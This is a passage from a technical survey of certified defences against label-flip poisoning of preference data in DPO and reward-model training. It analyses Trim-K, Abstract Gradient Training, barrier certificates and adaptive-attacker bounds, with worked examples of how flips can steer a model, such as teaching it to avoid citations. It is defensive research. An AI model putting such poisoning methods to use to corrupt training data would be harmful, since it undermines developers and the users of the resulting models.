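A bound on how far the weights move also bounds how far the policy moves. If every feature vector has length at most 1, the KL divergence between two log-linear policies is at most half the squared distance between their weights. Both bounds are looser when β is small, because the gradient shift is proportional to β but the curvature is proportional to β². Lowering β from 1 to 0.1 multiplies the bound on the weights by ten and the bound on the divergence by a hundred.

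The factor σ(z)(1 − σ(z)) approaches zero as the policy becomes confident about a pair, so the curvature has no positive minimum over all weights. The penalty (λ/2)‖θ − θ₀‖² that Nika and colleagues add to the DPO loss fixes this by adding λ to the curvature everywhere, so k flips can't move the weights by more than g/λ.

The same argument certifies rankings by a linear reward model with a penalty on its weights. If the model prefers one response by a margin M, and u is the difference between the two responses' features, the ranking survives any k flips for which

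|u|·g/λ < M.

Suppose there are 86,000 pairs, all feature differences have length 1, λ is 0.001 and the margin is 0.5. It follows from the identity that the ranking is certified against 42 flips. Here λ multiplies a penalty on the average loss. With the summed loss that Nika and colleagues use, the same penalty would have λ = 86. Neither Yang and colleagues nor Nika and colleagues compute such a certificate for a real reward model. A developer could raise λ to get a larger radius, but that would also shrink the margins.

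### Removing the pairs with the highest scores

*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, by the three researchers behind the attack, uses the identity for defence. Its first method, Trim-K, computes every pair's score, removes the k pairs with the highest scores and runs DPO on the rest. The removed pairs are the ones whose labels would do the most damage if flipped, and Trim-K doesn't try to find out which labels actually were. The score doesn't depend on which response the label favours, so the attacker can't use flips to influence which pairs stay.

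Their second method, Soft-Trim-K, keeps all the pairs but weights the pair at rank r ≤ k by exp(−(k + 1 − r)/τ). It approaches Trim-K as τ approaches zero and ordinary DPO as τ grows. With the settings they used most, k = 48,000 and τ = 20,000, the pair with the highest score keeps 9% of its weight and the pair at rank 24,000 keeps 30%.

The researchers compare the result with ordinary DPO on the full clean dataset. The gradient under Trim-K can differ from that ideal for two reasons. Removing pairs changes the gradient even if nobody has flipped a label, and flips among the remaining pairs still have their effect. If δ is the highest score that remains after trimming, the total difference is at most

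(kδ + s₁ + … + s_k)/N + kδ/(N − k).

The first term bounds the bias from removing pairs, and the second bounds the effect of the flips that remain. Both bounds hold for any k flips, even those chosen by an attacker who knows about the defence.

The proof turns the limit B on the gradient difference into a limit on the weights by comparing two training runs from the same starting point, one with Trim-K on poisoned data and one with DPO on clean data. Each step of gradient descent with step size η adds at most ηB to the distance between the runs, but curvature also shrinks the existing distance by a factor of 1 − ηm. The distance can therefore never exceed B/m, however long training continues. With no curvature, it could grow by ηB at every step without limit.

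The curvature bound assumes that both runs stay within some distance R of the reference weights and that the remaining pairs' feature differences cover every direction in which training moves. Under these assumptions, the curvature has a positive minimum m. Both methods also have versions with a penalty on ‖θ − θ₀‖. The penalty raises the minimum to m + λ, but it can also add as much as λR to the bias, because the ideal is still DPO without a penalty.

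The guarantee fails if the attacker flips more than k labels. It also covers only training that uses the whole dataset at every step, but the researchers' experiments used random batches.

### Does the theorem favour trimming?

The limit for Trim-K is the limit for plain DPO, (s₁ + … + s_k)/N, plus two terms that can't be negative, so it is never lower. In the 60–40 example, where all the scores are equal, the limit for ten flips is 0.31 for Trim-K and 0.10 for plain DPO.

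Dividing by the curvature rarely changes which method has the lower limit. The full dataset has at least 1 − k/N times the curvature of the trimmed one, so when k is 1% of the data, plain DPO keeps the lower limit unless the removed pairs have an average score more than 199 times δ. The theorem therefore proves that Trim-K has a guarantee, but not that trimming is better than not trimming. The researchers acknowledge that the theorem does not rank the methods.

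A sharper proof could not help much as long as the goal is to match DPO on all the clean data. The clean dataset might be exactly what the defender received, or that dataset with the k highest-scoring labels reversed. If those pairs' feature differences point the same way, the two clean gradients differ by g. Any defence receives the same data in both cases, so its gradient must be off by at least g/2 in one of them. Trimming removes the suspicious labels but cannot recover the clean labels' contribution to the gradient.

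Trimming looks better when the baseline is Trim-K trained on unpoisoned data, which is the clean model in the usual sense. This comparison excludes the bias from removing pairs, leaving only kδ/(N − k). At 1% flips, this is lower than plain DPO's limit if the removed pairs score on average just over 1% higher than δ. The attacker then has less influence, but the model has learned from less data.

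### How loose the bound is

The researchers report no numerical values for their bounds, so the following is a separate calculation with round numbers. Suppose all feature differences have length 1 and spread over 384 dimensions, the number of features in their experiments. Let β = 1 and the attacker flip 1% of the labels.

The average of vvᵀ has a trace of 1, so its smallest eigenvalue is at most 1/384. Since σ(z)(1 − σ(z)) is at most ¼, the curvature is at most 0.00065. The limit on the gradient under Trim-K is 0.02 + 0.0101, or about 0.030. The limit on the weights is therefore at least 0.030/0.00065 = 46, and the limit on the KL divergence is above 1,000. This bound is vacuous, because even a policy that always gives a response to which the clean policy assigned a one-in-a-million chance has a divergence of only 14.

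Some of this looseness is easy to remove. The divergence also can't exceed twice the distance between the weights, which lowers its limit from 1,000 to 92. Plain DPO's limit on the gradient is 0.010, which gives a distance of 15 if the curvature is as high as possible. Yang and colleagues' paper on the attack gives a tighter limit on the sum of k shifts, based on the largest singular value of the matrix of all the shifts. This lowers the gradient limit to 0.0051 and the distance to 7.8 if the feature differences spread evenly over the 384 dimensions. The divergence could still be as high as 16.

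The assumption about the region causes a more serious problem. Two runs that stay within R of the reference weights can't be more than 2R apart, so the theorem is informative only if its limit is below 2R. But the limit grows with R, because the theorem uses the lowest curvature that any pair could have anywhere in the region. In this example, the limit is 46 for a tiny region and about 1,700 for R = 5, where the assumption alone gives a limit of 10. The theorem's limit can be below 2R only if the attacker flips less than about 0.04% of the labels (about 60 out of 160,000) and training stays within about 1.5 of the reference weights.

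With a penalty of λ = 0.001 and the usual comparison to the clean model, flipping 1% of the labels can move plain DPO by at most 0.010/0.001 = 10, without any assumption about the region. This is better, but 10 is still large when the features have length 1.

### Tests on the Stanford data

The researchers' largest experiment used 160,000 training pairs from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset. A small frozen text encoder turned each prompt and response into 384 numbers, and DPO trained one weight for each number. The policy assigns probabilities to 100 given responses per prompt rather than generating text. The researchers measured the KL divergence between the clean DPO policy and each trained policy on 5,000 held-out prompts.

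They flipped 30% of the labels in three ways: at random, on the pairs with the highest scores, and with the greedy version of their earlier attack. The greedy attack's target was a policy as far from the reference as the clean policy, but in the opposite direction. They gave the defence the true number of flips. In the table, lower values are better and "penalty" means λ = 0.001.

| Method | No flips | Random | Highest scores | Targeted |
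|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| DPO with penalty | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Trim-K with penalty | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Soft-Trim-K | 0 | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| Soft-Trim-K with penalty | 0.069 | 0.089 | 0.093 | 0.123 |

The best result, 0.018 instead of 0.155, occurs when the attacker flips exactly the pairs that Trim-K removes. The remaining 0.018 comes from training on 30% less data. An attacker who knew about the defence would instead flip labels among the pairs that Trim-K keeps, and none of the experiments tests such an attack.

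The targeted attack was not designed around the defence either, but only 42% of its flips fell on pairs that Trim-K removes. Trimming then made the policy worse than no defence, because more than half of the removed pairs had honest labels. The penalty alone reduced the divergence from 0.289 to 0.130, which is most of the improvement in the last column. Adding trimming reduced it to 0.118, and two existing methods designed for shifts in the data did slightly better.

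Even the improved policies had arguably learned little from the preferences. After the targeted attack, Trim-K with the penalty ended 21.2 from the clean DPO weights. The reference weights were about 20 from the clean weights, a distance that follows from how the researchers placed the attacker's target. By this measure, a developer would have ended slightly closer by skipping preference training and keeping the reference policy. That policy was unusually good, though, because the researchers had trained it on the same pairs before the attack.

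Converting these weight distances to probabilities also gives a loose bound. When the attacker flipped the pairs with the highest scores, DPO's weights moved by 25.2. Half the square of that distance bounds the divergence at 318, about 2,000 times the measured value of 0.155. The bound has to cover responses whose features differ as much as possible in exactly the direction the weights moved, but real responses differ much less in any one direction.

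To test whether the scores matter, the researchers also removed the same number of pairs at random, keeping the penalty. Removing pairs by score did better than random removal by 0.028 against the highest-score attack and by 0.009 against the targeted one. It did worse by 0.004 with random flips and by 0.009 on clean data, where high-scoring pairs are informative rather than poisoned. About 35,000 pairs had a score of zero, so flipping their labels would have no effect. This is probably because the encoder reads only the first 256 tokens of the prompt and response together, so a long prompt leaves no room for the response.

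### Smaller attacks and wrong budgets

Thirty percent is far more than most attackers could flip, and the researchers call it a stress test. They also ran the targeted attack on 6,000 pairs from each of three datasets, flipping 5% to 30% of the labels. These are the results for Anthropic's comparisons. The divergences can't be compared with those above because each prompt now has only two responses.

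| Labels flipped | DPO | DPO with penalty | Trim-K | Trim-K with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.015 | 0.039 | 0.015 | 0.039 |
| 10% | 0.034 | 0.048 | 0.038 | 0.048 |
| 20% | 0.083 | 0.065 | 0.104 | 0.066 |
| 30% | 0.120 | 0.072 | 0.150 | 0.071 |

With 5% of labels flipped, the penalty moves the policy more than twice as far from clean DPO as the attack alone does. The other two datasets, Stanford's and UltraFeedback, show the same pattern. The penalty helps on all three once at least 20% of labels are flipped, and adding trimming changes the result by at most 0.004. However, this attack is inefficient at small budgets. With 5% of labels flipped, it cancels only about 30% of the gradient it must cancel to reach its target, so a better attack might make the defence worthwhile at lower flip rates.

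In practice, a defender doesn't know how many labels the attacker flipped. In the 160,000-pair experiment, assuming that 30% of labels were flipped when none were worsened the result by 0.018 with Trim-K and 0.007 with Soft-Trim-K. In another test, the attacker flipped 20% of the labels and the defender's assumption ranged from 0% to 32%. With the penalty, the assumption hardly mattered. On Anthropic's data, for example, the divergence for Trim-K stayed between 0.063 and 0.064. Without the penalty, the divergence rose from 0.082 with no trimming to 0.110 when the defender assumed 32%.

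The researchers then chose the budget that gave the lowest divergence on separate held-out pairs. This isn't possible in practice because it requires access to the clean policy. For Trim-K without the penalty, the best choice in eight of nine runs was not to trim.

### A small neural network

The proofs cover only log-linear policies. In a neural network, a pair's score changes during training, and the loss no longer has the curvature that keeps two training runs close to each other. The researchers still tried both methods on a network with eight hidden units that took frozen features from the Stanford data as input, computing the scores once, at the start.

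With 30% targeted flips, the divergence was 0.213 for DPO, 0.141 with the penalty and 0.115 with both the penalty and Trim-K. Trimming without the penalty again made the divergence worse, at 0.297. Recomputing the scores every 500 steps lowered the best result to 0.106. At 5% flips, every version with the penalty did worse than plain DPO, while trimming alone did slightly better. Combining trimming with the penalty helped more here than in most of the log-linear tests. However, results from a network this small are weak evidence about a language model with billions of trainable weights.

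## Can the training run be bounded step by step, even against an attacker who adapts?

In a log-linear DPO policy, a flipped label shifts the gradient by a vector that stays the same throughout training, but in a neural network the shift depends on the current weights, which earlier poison may already have changed. A defender can still bound the outcome by tracking, at each training step, all the weights that an attack could have produced so far.

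### Abstract Gradient Training

In *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024, revised June 2026), Sosnin, Müller and colleagues call their version of this idea Abstract Gradient Training (AGT). AGT stores a lower limit θ_L and an upper limit θ_U for every weight. Both start at the weight's initial value, which poisoned training data cannot change. Each training step then widens the interval to contain every value the weight could reach.

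Suppose a batch has b pairs and the attacker may flip n of them. For each pair i, AGT computes the highest gradient Uᵢ that the pair could have at any weights inside the current intervals, and the highest gradient Ũᵢ it could have if the attacker also flipped its label. The average gradient is then at most

Δ_U = (1/b) · [Σ Uᵢ + the n largest values of (Ũᵢ − Uᵢ)].

A lower limit Δ_L follows in the same way from the n most negative changes. With step size α, the new intervals are

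θ_L ← θ_L − αΔ_U and θ_U ← θ_U − αΔ_L.

The proof is by induction. If the intervals contain the true weights before a step, they also contain them afterwards, because AGT accounts for all weights in the intervals and all permitted changes to the batch.

An attacker who can insert arbitrary text could produce a gradient of any size, so no finite interval would be wide enough. Against such an attacker, the developer has to clip gradients, limiting each pair's contribution to each weight's gradient to between −κ and κ. AGT then replaces the n lowest upper limits in the batch with κ. A smaller κ gives tighter bounds but usually a less accurate model.

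For a neural network, AGT finds the gradient limits by doing the usual forward and backward calculations with intervals instead of single numbers. For example, multiplying a weight between 0.9 and 1.1 by an input between 1 and 2 gives a result between 0.9 and 2.2. Sosnin and colleagues also adapt CROWN, which bounds each layer's output with linear functions. Neither method is always tighter, so they compute both and keep the tighter limit.

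### Two steps with 60 wins and 40 losses

In the example where A beats B in 60 of 100 comparisons, the only weight is the reward difference d. Training starts at d = 0 with a step size of 1 and uses all 100 pairs at every step. The average gradient is σ(d) − 0.6, and flipping ten labels can change it by 0.1 in either direction.

At d = 0, σ(d) is 0.5, so the gradient is between −0.2 and 0. After the first step, d is between 0 and 0.2. This interval is exact, because ten flips can produce either end.

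In the second step, σ(d) can be anywhere from 0.50 to 0.55, so the gradient is between 0.50 − 0.70 = −0.20 and 0.55 − 0.50 = 0.05. AGT subtracts the highest gradient from the lower limit and the lowest gradient from the upper limit, which gives an interval from −0.05 to 0.40. Because this interval includes negative values, AGT can no longer certify that A is ranked at least as high as B. But no choice of ten flips can make d negative, and the true range after two steps is 0 to 0.35.

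The error comes from combining values that cannot occur together. The gradient of 0.05 requires d = 0.2, but AGT subtracts it from d = 0. In real training, the gradient lowers d when it is high and raises it when it is low. AGT loses this correction because it updates each limit with the gradient from the other, which moves them further apart. After ten steps its interval runs from −2.3 to 3.3, while the true range is 0 to 0.78. With more training the true range approaches 0 to 0.85, but AGT's interval widens at every step.

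### Why larger models make it worse

Interval arithmetic loses information about how the weights are related in the same way. If a reward is the sum of 1,000 weights and each could be off by 0.01, it allows an error of 10, even though an attack that raises some weights may have to lower others. AGT also chooses the n most harmful pairs separately for each weight, while a real attacker has to choose one set of pairs for all of them.

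Uncertainty in one layer of a deep network carries into the next, and Sosnin and colleagues note that the bounds tend to weaken exponentially with depth. In their experiments, wider layers, higher learning rates and more poisoning also loosened the bounds, while larger batches tightened them. Label flips loosened them particularly strongly. In a small two-class example, allowing five flipped labels gave about the same uncertainty as allowing small changes to the inputs of 200 examples.

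After training, AGT passes a new input through the network using the final intervals. To certify a ranking, a developer would compute the lowest possible difference between the two responses' rewards and check that it is positive. Bounding the difference directly would be better than bounding each reward separately, because the same weights score both responses and much of the uncertainty may cancel.

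Reward models have an advantage here because choosing the preferred response is a two-way classification, and AGT gives tighter bounds for two-way classification than for problems with many classes. DPO's loss is also two-way, but computing it requires the log-probability of every token in both responses, and each token is a choice among the whole vocabulary.

### What Sosnin and colleagues tested

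None of the tests used preference data or a language model. The models were small, and most of the training runs were very short.

| Task | What they trained | Batch size | Passes through the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting household electricity use | A network with 50 hidden units in the basic version | 10,000 | 1 |
| Recognising handwritten digits (MNIST) | A classifier on 32 features per image | 60,000 | 3 |
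| Detecting disease in retinal scans | The dense layer of a small image network | 6,000 | 2 |
| Predicting a car's steering angle | The dense layers of a larger image network | 10,000 | 2 |

MNIST has 60,000 training images, so that run consisted of three gradient steps. Even then, AGT did not beat Levine and Feizi's voting among 3,000 models at any number of label flips. Sosnin and colleagues also compared AGT with Rosenfeld and colleagues' randomized smoothing, which AGT beat only when few labels were flipped. However, AGT needs only one model, and each step took about 1.3 to 10 times as long as in ordinary training.

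The retinal scan experiment is closer to how developers train reward models, because the network already had useful features before training on the untrusted data. Sosnin and colleagues first trained it on data that left out one disease, then fine-tuned it on scans of that disease, some of which might have wrong labels. Each batch of 6,000 contained 3,000 of the new scans. With fewer than about 600 wrong labels per batch, the certified accuracy was above the accuracy before fine-tuning. With more, the certificate no longer guaranteed that fine-tuning had helped.

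They also ran simple attacks to see how tight the bounds were. On the electricity data, the poisoned weights stayed close to the unpoisoned ones, while the intervals were much wider. A stronger attack might move the weights further, but the ten-step example above shows that intervals can be far too wide even when the worst attack is known exactly.

AGT applies to standard training algorithms, but Sosnin and colleagues acknowledge that useful guarantees often require larger batches or fewer passes over the data than usual. A developer may therefore have to change the training run to get a useful certificate.

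*MIBP-Cert* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2025) instead bounds the reachable weights with mixed-integer bilinear programs. These programs can represent the link between a weight and its own gradient, which interval arithmetic discards, but they can become very slow to solve as models grow. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2026) extends the interval method to differential privacy and to unlearning, where the aim is to bound the effect of removing someone's data.

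### A budget for every batch

AGT's budget n applies to each batch, not to the whole dataset. To certify against ten flips anywhere in a dataset, the developer has to set n to ten, because all ten could fall in the same batch. AGT then computes its bounds as if every batch could contain ten flips. With 86,000 pairs and batches of 64, up to 16% of each of the 1,344 batches would be treated as poisoned. Batches of 10,000 would lower the share to 0.1%, but a full pass through the data would then provide only nine training steps.

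The benefit of this wasteful assumption is that the certificate still holds if the attacker sees the current weights before choosing the next n flips. At each step, the proof covers all permitted changes to the current batch at all weights in the intervals.

The certificate still requires the honest part of each batch to be the same with and without the attack. It therefore does not cover repeated rounds of feedback like those of Bai and colleagues, in which early poison also changes the later honest comparisons.

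### Barrier certificates

AGT tries to contain all the reachable weights, but a defender may only need to know that training avoids the bad ones. Taheri and Zamani (2026), in *Probabilistic Robustness Certificates against Adversarial Attacks*, use a tool from control theory called a barrier certificate. They call a set of weights unsafe if the resulting model's accuracy falls below a chosen threshold. They then look for a function B of the weights w and the training step t with three properties:

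- At the start, B(w, 0) is at most 1 − ρ.
- At the end, after T steps, B(w, T) is at least 1 for all unsafe weights.
- No training step with permitted poison can raise B on average.

Since B cannot rise on average, its expected value at the end of training is at most 1 − ρ. If B is also never negative, Markov's inequality implies that the chance it ends at 1 or above is at most 1 − ρ, so training ends with safe weights with probability at least ρ. For example, if B starts at 0.05, the chance that training ends with unsafe weights is at most 5%. This probability comes from the randomness of training, such as the order of the data.

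The difficulty is finding B. An earlier version of this work, *Robustness Certificates for Neural Networks against Adversarial Attacks* (Taheri, Sabanayagam and colleagues, 2025), trains models on many poisoned datasets and labels the final weights as safe or unsafe. It fits a neural network to serve as B and checks the required properties on a finite sample of training runs. A statistical argument then bounds how often the properties fail on new runs, at a stated confidence level.

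This adds a second kind of uncertainty, unrelated to ρ. If someone checks a fixed function B on 1,000 sampled runs and finds no violation, they can be 99.9% confident that violations occur in fewer than 0.7% of runs sampled the same way. But an attacker chooses which pairs to flip rather than sampling them, and needs only one set of flips that works. Even 0.7% of the 6 × 10⁴² possible sets of ten flips in 86,000 pairs is 4 × 10⁴⁰ sets.

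Taheri and colleagues describe their guarantee as worst-case, which it would be if they had proved the properties for all weights and all permitted poison. They checked the properties only on samples, so the guarantee is closer to average-case robustness. It depends on which attacks they used to generate the training runs, and those runs may not include a rare but effective attack.

The threat model also differs from that of a label-flip certificate. The attacker cannot change labels but may alter any share of the training inputs, each by a limited amount. Jian and Yang's attack similarly alters pixels too slightly for people to notice, but it adds new pairs instead of altering existing ones. For text, a developer would have to define a small change, perhaps by the distance between numerical representations of the responses.

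Taheri and Zamani tested the method on three image datasets (MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10), not on preference data. Their certificate concerns accuracy over a whole test set, which could miss the harm that matters in a reward model. For example, Baumgärtner and colleagues' attack barely affected accuracy on ordinary pairs. To rule out such an attack, the developer would have to include the behaviour it induces in the definition of unsafe weights.

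### When does adapting help an attacker?

An adaptive attacker can look at the current model before each contribution, while a static one chooses all the poison in advance. If the rest of the data and all the random choices are fixed and known, adapting gives no advantage, because a static attacker could simulate the whole run and choose the same poison. Adapting helps when the attacker cannot predict the run, for example because honest users keep sending new feedback.

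*Keeping up with dynamic attackers* gives a certificate against an attacker who adapts during training. Training receives one contribution z at a time and updates the weights from θ to θ′. With probability ε the attacker chooses z from a permitted set, and otherwise z comes from honest users. The attacker knows the current weights and everything that happened before. Over a long run, a fraction ε of the data is poisoned, but any number of the contributions in a given stretch may be poisoned.

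This makes training a Markov decision process, a standard model of repeated choices in a system with some randomness. The state is the current weights θ, the attacker's action is the next poisoned contribution, and the attacker's reward is a measure of damage ℓ(θ). The attacker tries to maximize average damage over an unlimited number of steps. This objective differs from the regret bounds in online learning from corrupted comparisons, which compare the learner's choices with the best available ones.

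### Any function gives a bound

Searching all possible strategies is hopeless, because a strategy has to specify a contribution for every possible set of weights. But the defender can choose any bounded function λ of the weights and compute

C = the maximum over θ and z of { ℓ(θ) + E[λ(θ′)] − λ(θ) }.

Here z is the attacker's choice, and E averages over whether z is used and what honest users send if it isn't. No attack strategy can then raise the long-run average damage above C.

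To see why, rearrange the definition. At every step t,

ℓ(θ_t) ≤ C + λ(θ_t) − E[λ(θ_{t+1})].

Now take expectations and add up T steps. Each value of λ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, except for the first and the last, so

total expected damage ≤ T·C + λ(θ₁) − E[λ(θ_{T+1})].

Dividing by T leaves C plus a term that shrinks to zero as training continues. The same argument works if λ is only bounded from below.

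The function λ accounts for damage that an action makes possible later. A contribution may do little immediate harm but move the weights to a point where the next one can do a lot. If λ is high at such points, moving there counts against the attacker's limit right away. A poor choice of λ still gives a valid bound, but the bound may be vacuous.

The researchers also derive this result through linear programming. They write the attacker's problem as a search over strategies and long-run distributions of the weights, with the constraint that one more training step leaves the distribution unchanged. The function λ sets the penalty for violating this constraint. A real strategy satisfies the constraint and incurs no penalty, so when the penalty replaces the constraint, the best value is at least as high as the attacker's true optimum (weak duality). Under further conditions, the best possible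 λ gives exactly the attacker's optimum.

The proof allows the distribution of honest contributions to depend on the current weights, so the bound could in principle cover honest feedback that changes with the model. However, the certificates the researchers compute assume that this distribution is fixed.

### Estimating a mean

The simplest case has one weight θ, whose correct value is the mean μ of the honest contributions. Each step moves θ a fraction α of the way toward the new contribution. Damage is the squared error e², where e = θ − μ. Honest contributions have variance s², and the attacker's contributions must be within distance R of μ.

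If a is the attacker's contribution minus μ, then choosing λ = c·e² gives

E[λ(θ′)] = c·[(1 − α)²e² + 2α(1 − α)ε·a·e + α²(εa² + (1 − ε)s²)].

Adding e² − c·e² gives the expression to maximise. The attacker does best with a contribution as far from μ as possible, on the side where θ already is, so a has size R and the same sign as e. What remains is a quadratic in |e|, which has a finite maximum if cα(2 − α) is greater than 1. Choosing c to make that maximum as small as possible gives

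C = (p + √(p² + q))²,

where p = (1 − α)εR/(2 − α) and q = α(εR² + (1 − ε)s²)/(2 − α).

Suppose 5% of contributions are poisoned, s = 1, R = 2 and α = 0.02. Then p is 0.0495, q is 0.0116 and C is 0.028. The long-run squared errors compare as follows.

| Attacker | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| None | 0.010 |
| Static, always submits μ + R | 0.022 |
| Adaptive, pushes θ further from μ on whichever side it is | about 0.025 |
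| Certified limit for any attacker | 0.028 |

The static attacker's best strategy is to push in the same direction every time. But noise in the honest contributions sometimes carries θ to the other side of μ, where this attacker's next push reduces the error. The adaptive attacker reverses direction when θ crosses μ, so it always pushes θ away from μ. The certificate is about 14% above the error this attack achieves, so it is nearly tight here.

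Smaller steps make adapting less useful. With α = 0.002, the certified limit falls to 0.0122 and the static attack achieves 0.0111. As α approaches zero, both approach (εR)² = 0.01, because random fluctuations disappear and only the bias from the poison remains. However, with α = 0.002 the learner needs about ten times as many contributions to find the mean.

Interval bounds would become far too loose on this problem. AGT combines each limit with the gradient at the opposite limit, so it would multiply the existing uncertainty by 1 + α at every step. With α = 0.02, the uncertainty would be about 400 million times larger after 1,000 steps. The bound with λ = c·e² avoids this growth because it accounts for how each step pulls θ back toward the data.

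The certificate bounds the average damage over time, so it does not limit the damage at a particular moment, such as the day the developer releases the model. Early damage can also exceed C. If θ starts at distance 1 from μ, the extra term in the proof can add as much as 0.036 to the average over the first 1,000 steps.

*Keeping up with dynamic attackers* also proposes adding random noise to each update as a defence, and reports that noise chosen using the certificate greatly reduced the error in 20-dimensional simulations. The formula does not explain this reduction. Noise of variance v adds cα²v to the quantity being maximised, and c must be positive, so more noise can only raise the certified limit.

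### A reward model trained on ratings

The researchers also applied their method to a simple reward model trained on ratings of individual responses, not on preference pairs. The ratings came from HelpSteer, a public dataset in which people score responses from 0 to 4 on qualities such as helpfulness and correctness.

A frozen language model, BERT, turned each prompt and response into a list of features, which the researchers reduced to the 30 directions with the most variation. They added a constant and scaled the features so that each list x had length at most 1. The reward was a linear function, θ·x. They converted the ratings to a scale from −1 to 1 and multiplied each x by its rating to get a vector z. For a response with the middle rating, z was all zeros, so the model learned nothing from it.

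Training minimised the hinge loss with a penalty on large weights,

max(0, 1 − θ·z) + (τ/2)‖θ‖²,

with one gradient step for each rating. If θ·z is already above 1, the rating has no effect and the step only shrinks the weights slightly. Otherwise the step also adds αz to them. The attacker could submit any z of length at most 1, which is more freedom than choosing a false rating for a real response. The damage was the average hinge loss on a target set of ratings.

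The certificate again uses a quadratic λ, but the hinge loss makes the maximum harder to find. The researchers solve the problem separately for the cases where the attacker's contribution does and doesn't change the weights, then take the larger answer. They also let each honest rating be partly active, although in reality it either affects the weights or doesn't. This makes the problem convex and so easier to solve. It can only raise the maximum, so the certificate remains valid but becomes looser.

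How far poison can move the weights depends heavily on the penalty τ. Without help from honest data, poison that arrives with probability ε can hold the weights at a length of up to ε/τ if that ratio is below 1. Otherwise the limit is √(ε/τ), because a contribution stops adding to the weights once θ·z exceeds 1. The researchers used τ from 0.003 to 0.06 in their image experiments and a similar range for HelpSteer. With 5% poison, the limit is about 4.1 at the weakest penalty in that range and 0.8 at the strongest. They chose the penalty and step size by minimising a weighted sum of the ordinary loss and the certificate.

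The certificates were compared with attacks that could see the current weights. Two of the attacks used gradients to find a z that would increase the damage, and another flipped the label of an arbitrary example. In the image tests, with 1% to 5% poison, the loss under every attack stayed below the certificate. On HelpSteer, for both helpfulness and correctness, poorly chosen settings had high certificates and were vulnerable to the attacks, while settings with low certificates were more robust. This suggests the certificate is useful for choosing between settings even where it is loose.

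These results appear in plots without stated values, but a certificate can be judged against two reference points. The penalty keeps the norm of the weights at or below 1/τ, so the hinge loss can never exceed 1 + 1/τ, which is about 18 at the strongest penalty and 334 at the weakest. A model that gives every response a reward of zero has a loss of exactly 1, so a certificate above 1 does not guarantee that the poisoned reward model is better than having none. The tested attacks may understate the danger, because each contribution is chosen for its immediate damage, without planning several contributions ahead.

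The theorem should carry over to preference pairs because it uses only the vector z. A developer could replace the rated features with the difference between the features of the preferred and rejected responses, scaled to length at most 1. Training would then use the hinge loss on pairs instead of the Bradley-Terry loss, and a label flip would reverse the sign of z. No one appears to have computed this certificate. It would not cover a deep network, because the proof needs fixed features, and training all the layers of a reward model changes the features at every step.

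## How close to the true reward can a learner get when part of the data is corrupt?

Most of the certificates so far compare the poisoned model with the clean one. A recovery guarantee instead bounds the learned policy's loss, which is a good policy's average true reward minus the learned policy's.

The proofs assume sufficient coverage and honest labels that follow the Bradley-Terry model, with a true reward that is linear, θ\*·φ(x, y), in known and fixed features φ. The learner usually also has to know an upper bound on the corrupt fraction ε. Even honest annotators can violate the Bradley-Terry assumption, for example if their disagreements reflect different tastes rather than random noise.

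### Two models of contamination

In Huber contamination, each pair comes from the honest distribution with probability 1 − ε and from a distribution the attacker chooses with probability ε. The attacker doesn't see the honest pairs and can't choose which ones to replace. In strong contamination, the attacker reads the whole clean dataset and then replaces up to εN of its N pairs.

Suppose people prefer A to B 60% of the time. A strong attacker who controls 5% of the labels can change wins for A into wins for B, which lowers A's share to 55%. A Huber attacker also supplies 5% of the data and can make every one of those labels a win for B, but they replace honest wins for B as well as for A, so A's share falls only to 57%.

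*Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2026) calls its corruption model Huber contamination, but the attacker inspects the dataset and may change both the responses and the labels in any ε fraction of it, which is strong contamination. In *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (Zhou, Wu and Orabona, 2025), the attacker also inspects the whole dataset but can change only the labels.

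### Why some error never vanishes

Suppose that A wins 60% of a very large number of comparisons and that an attacker may have flipped 5% of the labels. If people prefer A 55% of the time, the attacker changed wins for B into wins for A, and the true reward difference is 0.20. If they prefer A 65% of the time, the attacker did the reverse, and the true difference is 0.62. The learner receives the same data in both cases, so any estimate must be wrong by at least 0.21 in one of them, however many comparisons there are.

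For small ε, the unavoidable error in the reward difference is about ε/(p(1 − p)), where p is the observed share of wins. This is 4ε when people are evenly split and 21ε when 95% of them agree. When nearly everyone agrees, it is hard to estimate how much better the winner is, because a large change in reward hardly changes the share of wins.

That uncertainty is harmless if the learner only has to choose between those two responses, since the winner is obvious. It matters when the observed count is 50–50, because people may then prefer A 55% of the time or B 55% of the time. A learner who always picks A loses 0.20 if people prefer B, and one who tosses a coin loses 0.10 on average in either case. No rule can guarantee an average loss below 0.10.

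### Coverage

An attacker can do more damage by concentrating label flips where honest data are scarce. Suppose 2% of the pairs differ in whether the response cites a source, and honest annotators prefer the citation in 75% of them. An attacker who can flip 1% of all labels can flip half of these pairs and lower that share to 25%, which teaches the model to avoid citations everywhere. If 20% of the pairs had differed in this way, the same number of flips would have lowered the share only to 70%.

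Uniform coverage rules out such thinly covered features. It requires the average of (u·v)² to be at least some positive number ξ for every unit vector u, where v is the feature difference of an honest pair. If feature differences have length at most 1, these averages add up to at most 1 over d perpendicular directions, so ξ can't exceed 1/d.

This condition is demanding because it requires comparisons about things that no sensible policy would do. A weaker condition concerns only a good target policy and a reference policy. The feature differences between their responses to the same prompt have an average (u·v)² in each direction. The relative condition number κ is the largest ratio, over all directions, of this average to the same average in the dataset. If neither policy ever insults the user, κ can be small even though no pair in the dataset contains an insult.

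### Estimating the reward

When only labels can change, ordinary maximum likelihood is enough. The proof works like the shift bound for linear reward models but starts from the true weights θ\*, where the average loss on honest pairs would have a gradient of zero apart from sampling error, which shrinks like 1/√N. The flips change this gradient by at most ε. If reward differences never exceed B, the curvature of the loss is at least γξ, where γ = 1/(2 + e^B + e^(−B)). Dividing the gradient by the curvature gives

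‖θ̂ − θ\*‖ ≤ (ε + c/√N)/(γξ),

where θ̂ are the fitted weights and c depends on the confidence level. This is essentially how Zhou and colleagues prove their result under uniform coverage. The learner doesn't have to know ε to compute this estimate.

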